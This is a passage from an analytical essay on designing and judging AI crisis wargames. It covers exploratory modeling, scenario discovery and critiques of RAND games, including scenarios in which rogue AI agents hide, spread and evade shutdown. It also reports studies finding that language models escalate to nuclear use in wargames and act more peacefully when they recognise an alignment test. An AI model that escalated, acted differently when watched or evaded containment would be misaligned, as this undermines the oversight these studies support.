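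Bankes worked on these programs several years before he published his case for exploratory modeling. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains how to build an Ivan. The analyst writes a short essay about Ivan's view of the world, strategy and temperament, fills in a checklist on matters such as his willingness to use nuclear weapons, and sketches the choices he would see in a few key situations. The analyst then turns these into many if-then rules. One rule might have Ivan treat NATO's mobilization as a warning of conventional war in Europe. The rules looked enough like English for people with little programming experience to read and change them.

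The center did get prototypes working, and its researchers used an interim system for trial experiments on a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in an intercontinental nuclear exchange. Writing the rules was also useful in itself, because two analysts who seemed to disagree about whether the Soviets would use nuclear weapons might find they actually disagreed about how plausible the situation was.

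Expert systems, a popular kind of AI program at the time, copied the rules of people with long experience of a task. The researchers had no experts with proven rules to copy, because there had been few superpower crises and no superpower wars. Davis and colleagues judged the prototypes by holding small seminar games and noting that the models covered most of the issues the participants thought important. They admitted that this judgment was subjective. The prototypes still needed a reasonable set of Ivans and Sams, better treatment of time pressure and rules for more parts of the world. The software evolved into a military model called JICM, but according to a footnote in a National Academies volume, the original technology wasn't powerful enough for the exploration that later became feasible.

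There are no proven rules for how a runaway AI agent would behave either. But a designer can copy the idea of several Ivans by writing one agent that hides, one that bargains and one that spreads as fast as it can, then checking which conclusions hold for all three.

### Generating scenarios by the thousand

In later work, RAND researchers used computers to produce the scenarios themselves. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) describes two experiments. One started from a reasonable but untested mathematical model. The other started without a model, from a list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another. The list came from a single analyst's thinking and a group brainstorm. The researchers then tried several statistical methods to make sense of the results.

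They judged the technique by four measures: whether it can do without a good initial model, how many dimensions of the problem it considers, how thoroughly it explores them, and how good the resulting knowledge is. A human game needs no formal model, and a player can introduce a dimension nobody had considered, but ten sessions explore at most ten points among thousands. A scenario generator covers the possibilities much more densely, though only along the dimensions it starts with. A list of conditions also describes situations rather than outcomes, so someone still has to model or play what happens next.

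RAND found the technique encouraging but in need of much development. One proposed use was identifying crucial issues worth testing in games. In Seoul, by contrast, the game produced new material for the model. An AI crisis program could use both approaches, with players adding conditions to the list and the computer finding combinations worth playing in a session.

### Language models as players

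Writing rules by hand was slow, and rule-based players could only make moves that someone had foreseen. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a program in which language models play games without a fixed list of moves. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They expect AI systems to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, so they argue for more research on safety and on how the systems reach their decisions. Having one language model both play and umpire becomes more dangerous as the number of runs grows, because the same misjudgment can enter every run.

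*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a game between language models that played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models could write any moves they liked. At first they also set their own aims, and the states avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use.

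League and Dawson had expected escalation because of earlier studies, including one by Kenneth Payne. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes Payne's tournament, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers and signaled their intentions each turn before acting. According to League and Dawson, 95 percent of Payne's simulations included tactical nuclear use. Payne attributes the escalation to the models themselves, others blame training text full of deterrence theory, and League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives.

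Their own game can't settle this, as they admit. They ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since he used a menu of moves and specified goals. If Red kept its new weapons in the final version, the objective may have led to nuclear use only in combination with them.

They propose to keep the model version and scenario fixed while varying whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu, and whether players set their own goals or receive them. That makes four combinations, and they think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 75 runs of each, the standard error of the difference in nuclear-use rates between any two combinations would be at most about 8 percentage points, so an effect as large as the one they seem to have seen would be obvious. League and Dawson say AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, whereas human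 games produce dozens over months.

### Why a thousand runs may be worth less than three

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't make a language model behave like a person. The earlier formula for the result of a run needs another term:

*y* = *m*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *e*.

The new term, *b*(*x*), is this language model's average result in case *x* minus the human average, *m*(*x*). Averaging *n* runs reduces the typical size of *e* to *σ*/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged, so the typical error of the average is √(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*).

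Suppose *σ* is three days, as before, and the language model takes on average two days less than human groups would to contain the agents. The typical error is then 3.6 days with one run, 2.2 with ten and 2.0 with a thousand, while the average of three human groups has a typical error of 1.7 days. League and Dawson compare the bias to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which makes the steak seem too heavy however many times one weighs it.

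Using several language models helps only with biases they don't share, because averaging their results doesn't remove a tendency they all have. Some biases do differ between models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models in its study became less willing to start a war when told that the question was an alignment test, which checks whether their values are acceptable.

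If the bias is the same in two cases, it may sometimes cancel out when an analyst compares them, but the comparison still misleads if the player ignores how the cases differ. When League and Dawson had language models play Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An analyst who trusted those runs would conclude that the changed assumptions made no difference, when the models were only repeating history.

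Prompts also may not give AI players the variety of human players. League and Dawson consider the ability to specify an AI player's background an advantage. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues tested something similar in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that 107 national security experts also played. They found that simulated players agreed with one another to an absurd degree, and that describing them as pacifists or sociopaths made no difference. The study dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such descriptions better. A designer can check by giving the same case to teams with different descriptions and comparing their decisions.

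### Suggesting cases or supplying evidence

In a War on the Rocks essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie conclude that games between language models provide data about those models, not about the human behavior behind conflicts. League and Dawson agree about human wars, but add that AI systems will probably advise the people who make strategic decisions, so how those systems behave is worth studying too.

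This reply is especially relevant to an AI crisis game, because one of the actors really is an AI. If a language model plays the runaway agents, each run is evidence of how that model behaves under those instructions. But a model that recognizes the exercise as a test may behave differently from one that has escaped, and the result from the 20 models suggests this is a serious problem. The runs are also weak evidence of what a later or more capable model would do.

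Using language models to *suggest* cases for people to play is much less demanding. The designer could have the models play all 81 cases of the containment game ten times with each strategy, for a total of 1,620 runs, and read the strangest ones. In one run, perhaps, the committee asks a rival AI company for help and the agents get into that company's systems as well. This doesn't show that officials would ask for help, but if a security engineer finds the scenario plausible, it is worth trying with a human group, whose choices are evidence about how officials decide.

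The designer shouldn't rely on language models to select all the cases, though. If the models behave unremarkably in a case, the designer may never give it to a human group, even though officials might have done something surprising. One safeguard is to reserve some human sessions, say a third, for cases chosen at random. The designer can then have language models play the same cases and compare the results, which gives a direct estimate of *b* for at least a few cases.

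A language model can also play one side in a game against people. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports an Arctic defense game in which players from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team. Each turn, the AI had to weigh Russian strategic priorities, institutional influences and limits on escalation rather than follow a script. NSI concluded that AI can sustain effective adversary behavior that puts pressure on human decision makers. Davis, Bankes and Kahan had planned a similar role for their Ivans in 1986. The NATO players' decisions provide the same kind of evidence as in any other game, but Russia's moves are an assumption that the designers should vary.

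### A computer model of AI policy

AI policy doesn't yet seem to have an exploratory computer model like those that water planners use. A 2026 project proposal calls for computational exploratory modeling of AI governance. Its author had seen strategic scenarios, models for particular research questions and many probabilistic forecasts, but knew of nobody doing this kind of modeling. The proposed software would use an existing toolkit, such as the EMA Workbench, to generate tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks would use it to find where their policies fail and to choose signposts, which are observable events that show in advance that a plan should change.

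No such model seems to have appeared since. Perhaps the closest is *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), which simulates the organizations around AI testing, including media, funders and regulators. The actors' decisions can be generated by either simple rules or language models. The researchers subjected the simulated system to an outside shock, removed incidents from it and swapped one language model for another. These are good ways to check a simulation, but they don't search for policies that hold up across many different assumptions.

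The proposal explains its method with the board game Othello. A player tests simple strategies on billions of simulated games, finds the situations in which the better strategy fails and works on those. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because the rules of Othello are known. In AI policy, the rules are part of what people disagree about, so a billion runs under one set of rules would test a policy against only one opinion of what the rules are.

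The XLRM lists from robust decision making indicate roughly what the model would have to contain. The uncertain factors might include a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the survival of its chip factories, the speed of AI progress and one developer's lead over the others. The levers would be policies that a real organization could adopt, such as export controls, emergency powers over data centers or an agreement with China. The model would need several rival versions of the relationships, for example one in which a short lead in AI soon becomes decisive and another in which competitors catch up. It would have to report outcomes separately, because a policy that prevents loss of control may also concentrate power, and let policies change partway through a run so that it could test signposts.

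The model would also need rules for how governments and companies respond to one another, and games are one of the few ways to get them. If six groups of officials hear about a blockade and four of them propose emergency controls on data centers, the analyst should write one version of the government that imposes controls and another that doesn't, and run both, rather than assign a two-thirds probability to controls. The analyst should also record whether each rule came from a game, a historical case or a guess, so that critics know which ones to challenge.

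Such a model would be easy to overbuild and could end up like the combat simulation in Bankes's fable. A first version needs to cover only one decision, such as whether to give officials the power to disconnect data centers. The proposal also notes that if several think tanks adapted the same base model, their mistakes would become more alike. Two small models built by teams that don't share code would reduce that risk. If a policy failed in only one of them, the difference would lead analysts to an assumption worth debating.

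## Analyzing the runs and comparing strategies

Nobody can read through several thousand computer runs, and their average depends on which cases the analyst included. Robust decision making reduces the runs to a few questions officials can debate, chiefly under what conditions a strategy fails and how likely those conditions must be before another strategy becomes the better choice. Parts of the method need far more runs than a game with human players can provide.

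### The robust decision making cycle

Analysts and officials first fill in the XLRM lists and propose some strategies, which may be the plans already under discussion. The analysts run every strategy in every case and look for conditions the failures have in common. They then show officials what each strategy would gain and lose compared with the others. Officials usually respond by changing a strategy or inventing a new one, and the analysts run that through the cases as well.

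When a recommendation depends on agreed probabilities, an opponent can attack the probabilities without discussing the plan. Under robust decision making, two officials who expect very different crises can still agree that a plan fails when the agents have spread worldwide, and discuss what to do about it.

Lempert and colleagues divide the work between people and computers. People are good at noticing patterns and thinking up strategies, but they also readily ignore inconvenient facts. People therefore propose a strategy, and the computer searches for cases in which it fails. Analysts repeat this cycle until they run out of time or ideas, or until officials decide that they can accept the remaining failures.

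### Growth and the environment over a century

In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which tracks income, population and the environment in the rich North and the developing South. Growth adds pollution, innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output, and pollution above an unknown threshold damages the environment's capacity to support people. The model has 43 inputs, and they kept only values that reproduced past trends and a range of existing forecasts. They scored outcomes in four ways, using income and life expectancy with or without the environment, for either the North alone or the whole world.

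The researchers began with 16 fixed policies, each of which speeds up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, adds one percentage point a year in both regions. It did well on Northern income and life expectancy, but on the score that included the South and the environment, it did very badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A more drastic policy, Crash Effort, coped with those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have solved itself. All 16 policies failed badly on at least one score over a wide range of futures. Doing nothing extra was also risky. In Scientific American's *Shaping the Future*, the same researchers note that growth and the fall in pollution per unit of output nearly matched in the 20th century. If that happened again, a small change in either rate could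 determine whether total pollution rose or fell.

In the next round, they tried policies that set a target and adjust each year to meet it. One of these, No Increase, kept emissions intensity from rising after 2010, whatever the cost. A computer search found a future in which cleaner growth in the South cost about ten times its historical level, and meeting the target wrecked the South's economy. The researchers responded with Safety Valve, which had the same target but relaxed it whenever the cost exceeded 1 percent of a region's output.

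They tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures and counted regret of more than two points as a failure. One point on their scale is roughly the difference between the 20th century as a whole and a century in which every decade was like the 1930s and 1940s. Safety Valve failed in 51 futures, and in those the best policy on average enforced looser targets regardless of cost.

To compare the two policies, the researchers supposed that each of the 51 futures was *φ* times as likely as each of the other 2,227. A policy's expected regret is then

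*E* = (2,227 × *E*ₛ + 51*φ* × *E*_f) / (2,227 + 51*φ*),

where *E*ₛ is its average regret in the futures where Safety Valve succeeds and *E*_f its average regret in the 51 where Safety Valve fails. Safety Valve has the lower expected regret unless *φ* is nearly 10.

"Ten times as likely" is a less safe margin than it sounds, because there are only 51 such futures. At *φ* = 10, their combined probability is 510/2,737, or about 19 percent. Someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance of a future like these should therefore choose the other policy. The calculation assumes that the futures within each group are equally likely.

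Another limitation of regret is that a policy can have none and still produce a dismal result. In the worst case for Safety Valve, pollution causes waves of epidemics in the South. Safety Valve scores −10 percent, and even the best available policy, which by definition has no regret, scores −2 percent. For such cases, Lempert and colleagues suggest looking for new kinds of policy, like public health measures, but their model was too simple to test them. They make no policy recommendations, and RAND colleagues stood in for the actual stakeholders.

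Analysts have since used the method for more practical decisions. In *Exploratory modelling and analysis to support decision-making under deep uncertainty*, Kahagalage, Turan and colleagues (2024) took a resource plan for the Royal Australian Navy that was optimal under fixed assumptions and tested it under many others. They concluded that relying on the best estimate of conditions can be misleading.

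### Finding the conditions for failure

Scenario discovery looks for a short description of the cases in which a strategy fails, such as "worldwide spread and no tested shutdown procedure." Analysts judge the description by two shares:

coverage = failures inside the region / all failures

density = failures inside the region / all cases inside the region.

A region with high coverage but low density includes most failures along with many successes. A region with high density but low coverage includes few successes but misses most failures. The region's description also has to be simple enough to use, which analysts usually judge by counting its conditions.

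The patient rule induction method (PRIM) is still the predominant tool, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). PRIM starts with a region that contains every case. At each step, it cuts a thin slice from the region along one factor, such as the tenth of cases with the lowest fuel price, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest density. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor choice does little harm. As the region shrinks, density tends to rise while coverage falls, and the analyst decides which of the resulting regions to use.

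EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates this on data from a study by Bryant and Lempert. They tested a plan for the United States to get a quarter of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and wanted to know when it would become unacceptably expensive. Of 882 cases, 89 were of interest. PRIM's final region had six conditions and a density of 100 percent but covered only 51 percent of the cases of interest. An earlier region had four conditions and a density of 77 percent, and covered 75 percent of them.

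The analyst then checked whether the four conditions were real patterns or accidents of the data. In ten repeats of the search on resampled data, three of the conditions appeared every time and the fourth appeared nine times. But the fourth was not statistically significant, so the analyst dropped it. The other three define a region that has 76 percent coverage and 72 percent density and is easy to describe: cheap biomass is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and demand for transport hardly responds to price. The analyst searched the remaining cases for another region but found nothing usable.

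Some analysts prefer classification and regression trees (CART), a method that repeatedly splits the cases in two. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better coverage and density but tends to need too many regions to interpret. On the renewable energy data, CART produced eight regions, and the best had 61 percent coverage and 64 percent density.

### Peeling the containment game

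Suppose an analyst builds a computer model of the invented containment game and runs targeted containment once in each of the 81 cases. It fails in 30 of them. PRIM might proceed like this:

| Region | Cases | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 81 | 30 | 100% | 37% |
| Spread beyond one data center | 54 | 27 | 90% | 50% |
| Worldwide spread | 27 | 18 | 60% | 67% |
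| Worldwide spread, no tested procedure | 18 | 16 | 53% | 89% |
| The same, without full foreign cooperation | 12 | 12 | 40% | 100% |

"No tested procedure" means that operators have only a draft or nothing. The analyst could reasonably stop at the fourth row.

 The last cut gets rid of two successes, but it also drops four failures and adds a condition for officials to remember.

These cuts aren't very patient, since the first removes a third of the cases. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* that PRIM has to remove a whole category at a time when a factor is categorical. They recommend dividing the improvement in density by the number of cases removed, so that PRIM doesn't favor a cut merely because it is large. With only 81 cases, the analyst can also check every simple region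 directly.

The other 63 cases contain 14 failures, so the analyst looks for another region among them. "No attribution and no cooperation" describes nine cases, two of which are already in the first region. Six of the seven new cases are failures. Together, the two regions hold 25 cases and 22 failures, so coverage is 22/30, or 73 percent, and density is 22/25, or 88 percent. The remaining eight failures are scattered among 56 cases, and it is better to list them individually than to invent a rule for them.

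The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The two officials in the example set different limits on how many people could lose essential services, so the analyst should repeat the search with each limit. If both searches find the same two regions, the officials can discuss the plan without first agreeing on a limit.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

A density of 89 percent means that containment failed in 16 of the 18 cases the designer included in which the agents are worldwide and operators have no tested procedure, counting each case once. It does not mean that containment has an 89 percent chance of failing under those conditions.

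In the example, both successes in that region have a drafted procedure and full foreign cooperation. If the designer had left out the "draft" level, the region would have nine cases, all failures, and its density would be 100 percent, even though the world would be the same. If officials are confident that operators have at least a draft and that other states will help fully, only three of the 18 cases fit, and containment works in two of them.

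To calculate a probability, someone must judge how likely each case is, and under deep uncertainty others may well reject those judgments. The regions are still useful to officials because they need to discuss the likelihood of only two situations instead of 81.

### Regret and the break-even probability

Suppose officials call a crisis severe if it falls in either failure region and mild otherwise. They estimate the average cost of each strategy, say in billions of dollars, and subtract the lower cost for each kind of crisis to get the regrets:

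| Strategy | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate isolation | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Targeted containment | 10 | 130 | 0 | 80 |

The largest regret is 30 for isolation and 80 for containment. A committee that wants to limit its worst mistake would choose isolation, and it wouldn't need to estimate any probabilities to do so. This is quite a cautious way to choose, since the committee would still pick isolation if only one crisis in a thousand were severe.

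A committee that cares about average cost needs to consider *p*, the probability that a crisis will be severe. The expected cost of isolation is 40 + 10*p*, and that of containment is 10 + 120*p*. These are equal when 110*p* = 30, so isolation has the lower expected cost when *p* exceeds 3/11 (about 27 percent). The regrets give the same threshold, 30/(30 + 80).

Suppose three officials put the chance of a severe crisis at 10, 20 and 50 percent. The first two would both choose containment, which has the lower average cost at 10 percent (22 against 41 for isolation) and at 20 percent (34 against 42). The third would choose isolation, which at 50 percent costs 45 on average against 70 for containment. To settle on a strategy, the officials only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below 27 percent.

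They may also disagree about the cost of containment. If one of them thinks it would cost 80 in a severe crisis instead of 130, the break-even probability rises to 50 percent. Two people who both put the chance at 35 percent could then favor different strategies because their cost estimates differ. Asking hospitals how long they could manage without their data centers would do more to settle that disagreement than another debate about AI.

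The failure regions hold 25 of the 81 cases, or 31 percent, which is just above the break-even point. Treating that share as a probability would mislead an analyst into recommending isolation simply because of how the designer had divided up the factors.

Robalino and Lempert did something similar with two probabilities in their study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. They compared the policies in 1,611 futures, then drew a chart with the probability of serious climate damage on one axis and the probability of obstacles to the spread of new technology on the other. The tax alone was better when both probabilities were low, and combining it with subsidies was better over most of the rest of the chart. A reader who distrusts subsidies can find their own estimates on the chart and see how much those would have to change before adding subsidies became the better policy.

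### Signposts and an adaptive plan

Officials may not have to choose one strategy for the whole crisis. Kwakkel describes adaptive planning as basing plans on observed developments instead of fixed dates. In the containment game, the committee could begin with containment and switch to isolation on day 4 if it sees signs that the crisis is severe.

The failure regions suggest what to watch for, but they have to be translated into signposts the committee can observe. In the example, "no attribution" means that investigators don't identify who is responsible at any point in the crisis, which nobody can know on day 4. The committee can only observe that there is no attribution yet, which is also true in some cases where the answer arrives on day 6. Worldwide spread is hard to observe too, because the agents may be hiding. A usable signpost might be that cloud companies on three continents have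 confirmed copies of the agents on their machines. Another might be that by the day 4 meeting investigators have named no one and no major state has agreed to shut down any hosts. The plan should also specify who checks each signpost and what the committee will do if the evidence is incomplete.

Officials don't need a signpost for the shutdown procedure, because they can find out today whether operators have tested one, and they can pay for the tests. In the computer cases with worldwide spread, containment fails in 16 of 18 without a tested procedure and in two of nine with one. That is a good argument for drills if the model accurately represents the effect of a tested procedure.

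Suppose the adaptive plan costs 15 in a mild crisis, because of occasional false alarms, and 70 in a severe one, because isolation starts three days late. Its regrets are 5 and 20, so its largest regret is lower than that of either original strategy. Its expected cost is 15 + 55*p*, which is the lowest of the three when *p* is between about 8 and 56 percent. The officials who put the chance at 10, 20 and 50 percent would now all choose the adaptive plan without changing their estimates.

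This depends on the committee switching on day 4. A computer model switches whenever its rule is met, but real officials might ask for another briefing. If they waited until day 10 and the cost of a severe crisis rose to 110, the adaptive plan would be the cheapest only for probabilities between 20 and 29 percent. A game with human players can help show whether officials act on a signpost they agreed to beforehand, so it would be worth holding a few sessions in which the signpost appears on day 4.

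### Working with a handful of human runs

PRIM is no use for nine human runs, because it would find a pattern in almost anything. In the nine-run array described earlier, any two runs share exactly one level. If containment failed in two runs, those runs would therefore have a condition in common. Only one other run would meet that condition, and adding one more condition would always exclude that run. The analyst would then have a region with 100 percent coverage and 100 percent density, even if both failures were pure bad luck.

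Three failures are little better. There are 84 ways to pick three runs out of nine, and 12 of them pick exactly the runs that share one level of one factor. If three failures occurred at random, a single condition would therefore appear to explain all of them perfectly one time in seven.

What a small set of runs does offer is a detailed record of what people decided and why. To compare runs, the analyst has to code that record, which means sorting each decision and reason into categories defined in advance. For every major decision, the coder might note:

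- the options that the group discussed, and who raised them;
- the option it chose, and any dissent;
- the reasons people gave at the time, kept apart from those they gave in the debriefing;
- the facts in the briefing that those reasons relied on;
- the umpire's ruling that followed.

Coders should also distinguish an option that a group rejected from one that nobody mentioned. If a group never talked about asking a rival AI company for help, it's wrong to report that the group opposed the idea.

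Two people should code the notes separately, ideally without knowing which result the sponsor hopes for. Suppose they classify 60 decisions as either cautious or forceful and agree on 48, or 80 percent. If each calls half the decisions forceful, they would agree on about 50 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this: (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6. That is moderate agreement, but the 12 disputed decisions need another look because the categories may be too vague. Agreement between coders also can't make up for poor notes.

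The analyst can then put the coded runs in a table. Here are five invented runs in which every group began with containment:

| Group | Spread | Foreign cooperation | Switched to isolation on day 4? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worldwide | None | Yes | Nobody abroad would shut anything down |
| B | Worldwide | Partial | Yes | More states were likely to refuse |
| C | Worldwide | Full | No | Allies were already shutting down hosts |
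| D | One country | None | Yes | The agents might escape to states that wouldn't help |
| E | One data center | None | No | All known copies were at one site |

The recorded reasons suggest that officials give up on containment when they expect the agents to reach machines that nobody will shut down. After the first two sessions, an analyst might have concluded that officials give up when the agents have spread worldwide. But Group C faced worldwide spread and stayed with containment, and Group D gave up on it when the agents were still in one country.

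That explanation fits all five groups, but the analyst came up with it after seeing them, so the fit is weak evidence. The next session should be able to prove it wrong. For instance, the agents might be in one country whose government refuses to help, while every neighboring state has promised to shut down any copy that crosses the border. If the explanation is right, the group should be slower to switch than Group D was. A single group that behaves otherwise might just be unusual, so the designer should plan more than one such session.

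It helps to have someone who doubts the conclusion search for contrary runs. That person should examine what happened within each run as well as compare the runs. If four members of Group A argued against isolation until the chair cut off the discussion, a table entry of "Yes" leaves out most of what happened.

Success in a few sessions does not show that a strategy is robust. In the sustainability study, the Slight Speed-Up strategy did well on all four scores in three well-known scenarios that an international group had written to represent very different futures. Yet Lempert and colleagues found that slight changes to the assumptions behind the bleakest scenario made the strategy fail disastrously. A strategy could likewise succeed in five games and still fail under slightly different assumptions.

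Human runs can still check a failure region that a computer model found. In the nine-run array, runs 3 and 6 (worldwide spread and no tested procedure) and run 7 (no attribution and no cooperation) fall inside the two regions found earlier. If groups contained the agents in all three runs, the analyst would have good reason to doubt the model. If they failed, the strength of the evidence would depend on how the umpire decided whether copies survived. An umpire who used the model's own rules would largely have reproduced its answer, and the only new evidence would be what the officials did and when.

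## Judging published AI crisis games

Most people who rely on an AI crisis game never play it. They read the report, or more often a summary of the report, and have to judge from that how much the game could have shown. Six questions cover most of what they need to know:

- What does the report claim, and is the claim about the players, the world or the best policy?
- Which assumptions did the designers change between runs?
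- Which assumptions stayed the same in every run?
- Who decided what the players' moves led to, and by what rules?
- What did the staff write down, and how did they turn their notes into findings?
- Does the wording of each conclusion stay within what the design could show?

The fixed assumptions are usually the hardest to find, because reports seldom list them. One way to find them is to ask whether any group of players could have changed a headline finding. A finding that the designers wrote into a briefing is a fixed assumption, because no group could have changed it.

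### The Day After format

RAND's AI crisis games adapt an older exercise called "The Day After . . .". According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, its researchers used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on computer networks. The players in the network exercise were senior national security officials and people from telecommunications and information systems companies. They worked through a turn-of-the-century war in which Iran fought the United States and its allies, centered on a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran the exercise six times over five months, revising it throughout.

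In the AI version, players advise twice on a worsening crisis and then look back at their first response. Smith and colleagues chose this format because they expect US policy on advanced AI to develop mainly during crises rather than in advance, so they want to know what officials will wish they had prepared, including ready-made plans ("playbooks").

It's a sensible way to get ideas from busy officials in two hours. But analysts who look for missing capabilities will find some in almost any scenario, so a long list of them is poor evidence that a government is badly prepared. It is more informative to see which capabilities players asked for, how many groups asked for each, and whether the briefing had suggested them.

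### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency, in which a cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents, is the most fully documented of RAND's AI games. The main finding of its October 2025 report is that players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected, and that players across all four runs wanted the government to invest in analyzing and attributing such attacks quickly. Worry and uncertainty about further attacks also inclined players toward more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps.

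Every group wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a way to shut down selected machines, a means of attacking the rogue agents, and a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. Ideas for the counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also asked for a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. In two runs, they wanted a plan for communicating with the public but couldn't agree on what to ask people to do. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response.

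These are mostly claims about what players wanted, which a discussion can show. It's less clear how many of the ideas were the players' own. Smith and colleagues write that attribution "emerged" as a key need, but the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and then invited players to consider who it was, so any competent group would have discussed it. In the designers' synopsis of the first turn, the government was also already considering military options and a shutdown of digital systems, and fictional staffs gave the players courses of action to discuss. The report doesn't reproduce those courses of action, so a reader can't tell whether the players thought of a targeted shutdown or approved one suggested to them.

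The players' judgment that the responses to different attackers were incompatible is more informative, because the designers' questions left groups free to choose much the same response whoever was responsible.

The report's counts also need careful reading. Even when all four groups raise a need, many other groups might not. By the detection formula, a need that only 47 percent of such groups would raise has about a one-in-twenty chance of coming up in all four. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary communications, but that doesn't mean the other three would have disagreed. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems of building shutdown switches into products, both while working backward to what might have prevented the crisis. Only some groups did that part of the exercise. If only those two did, then every group that did it discussed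 these problems.

Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The findings don't show which group said what, so a reader can't check whether the run made up entirely of officials differed from the one with nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. A one-page grid of those 19 items against the four runs would let readers answer most such questions.

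RAND changed the players between runs but barely changed the scenario. The four runs can therefore show how much groups differ in their reactions to one story about rogue agents, but not whether a different story would have changed those reactions.

RAND's team deliberately built the scenario around loss of control, while acknowledging that it is unclear how this might happen. The insurgency is an input to the game, so it can't be evidence that one is likely. Readers can easily forget this. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, similarly complains that news media treat the scenarios in AI companies' own planning exercises as evidence of the threat.

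Nobody adjudicated whether the players' advice would have worked. Smith and colleagues caution in a footnote that judgments about the best policies must wait until there are enough runs of an individual scenario. But more runs alone won't be enough if the second briefing stays the same whatever the players recommend.

The wording elsewhere is looser. RAND promotes the games as tools to "test strategies", but a game with a fixed second turn can't do that. Girven writes that the team is learning "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates." Learning that would require both a measure of decision quality and versions of a game with different rates of progress, and the Robot Insurgency report describes neither.

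The game would be much more useful for exploration if RAND kept the first turn and wrote three versions of the second, in which the attacker is China, a terrorist group or a rogue AI. Running each version with four groups would take 12 runs, or about 324 player-hours at RAND's usual rate. All 12 groups would provide evidence about how people reason before they know who the attacker is, and each would later review its first-turn advice. If groups in all three versions still supported hardening critical infrastructure, the case for calling it a no-regret option would be stronger, though it would still rest on the players' opinion.

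The design supports the conclusion that players who didn't know the attacker wanted very different responses to different suspects, and therefore wanted to identify the attacker quickly. No group had faster attribution, so the design can't show whether it would lead to a better response. Smith and colleagues propose giving it to players in future runs. Comparing those groups with groups that had to guess would show whether attribution changes the advice, which is much of the claim that it improves the response.

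### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

Predd and colleagues report on six runs of the game Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months and an American company that says it already has AGI asks its government for support. All players get the same story but hold different beliefs about AGI, and the report's most interesting finding concerns how those beliefs relate to the advice they give.

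Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored countering China's program or speeding up America's. Those who stressed safety risks were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

Predd and colleagues write that players' views on safety "motivated" their recommendations. They may have, but players brought those views to the game. Someone who has spent a career worrying about China might think that the first AGI would give its owner a lasting lead, play down the risk to humanity and want an aggressive policy, all because of that worry. The runs show only that these beliefs and recommendations went together. To test whether one causes the other, RAND could randomly give some groups an intelligence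 estimate that the lead would last for years and others an estimate that rivals would catch up within months.

The list of beliefs is useful for exploratory modeling even without that test, because a designer can use it to choose which assumptions to vary next: how long a lead lasts, how dangerous the system is, whether the company's claim is true and how soon the government must act.

The Viral Uplift report of April 2026 is based on more play, with ten exercises of about 12 people each. In its scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that players disagreed over whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The players gave the highest priority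 to better biological surveillance and early warning.

Ten runs make it fairly unlikely that one persuasive player produced that ranking. But every group faced a pandemic, which is when early warning looks most valuable. Players who learned of a planned attack from an informant might have put intelligence work first. As Smith and colleagues describe the format, players can also wish for any number of capabilities without giving anything up, which makes the ranking less informative than if they had to choose. A designer could give each group 100 points to divide among the capabilities, and change the scenario for half the groups to see how far the allocation shifts.

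### Three exercises in Europe

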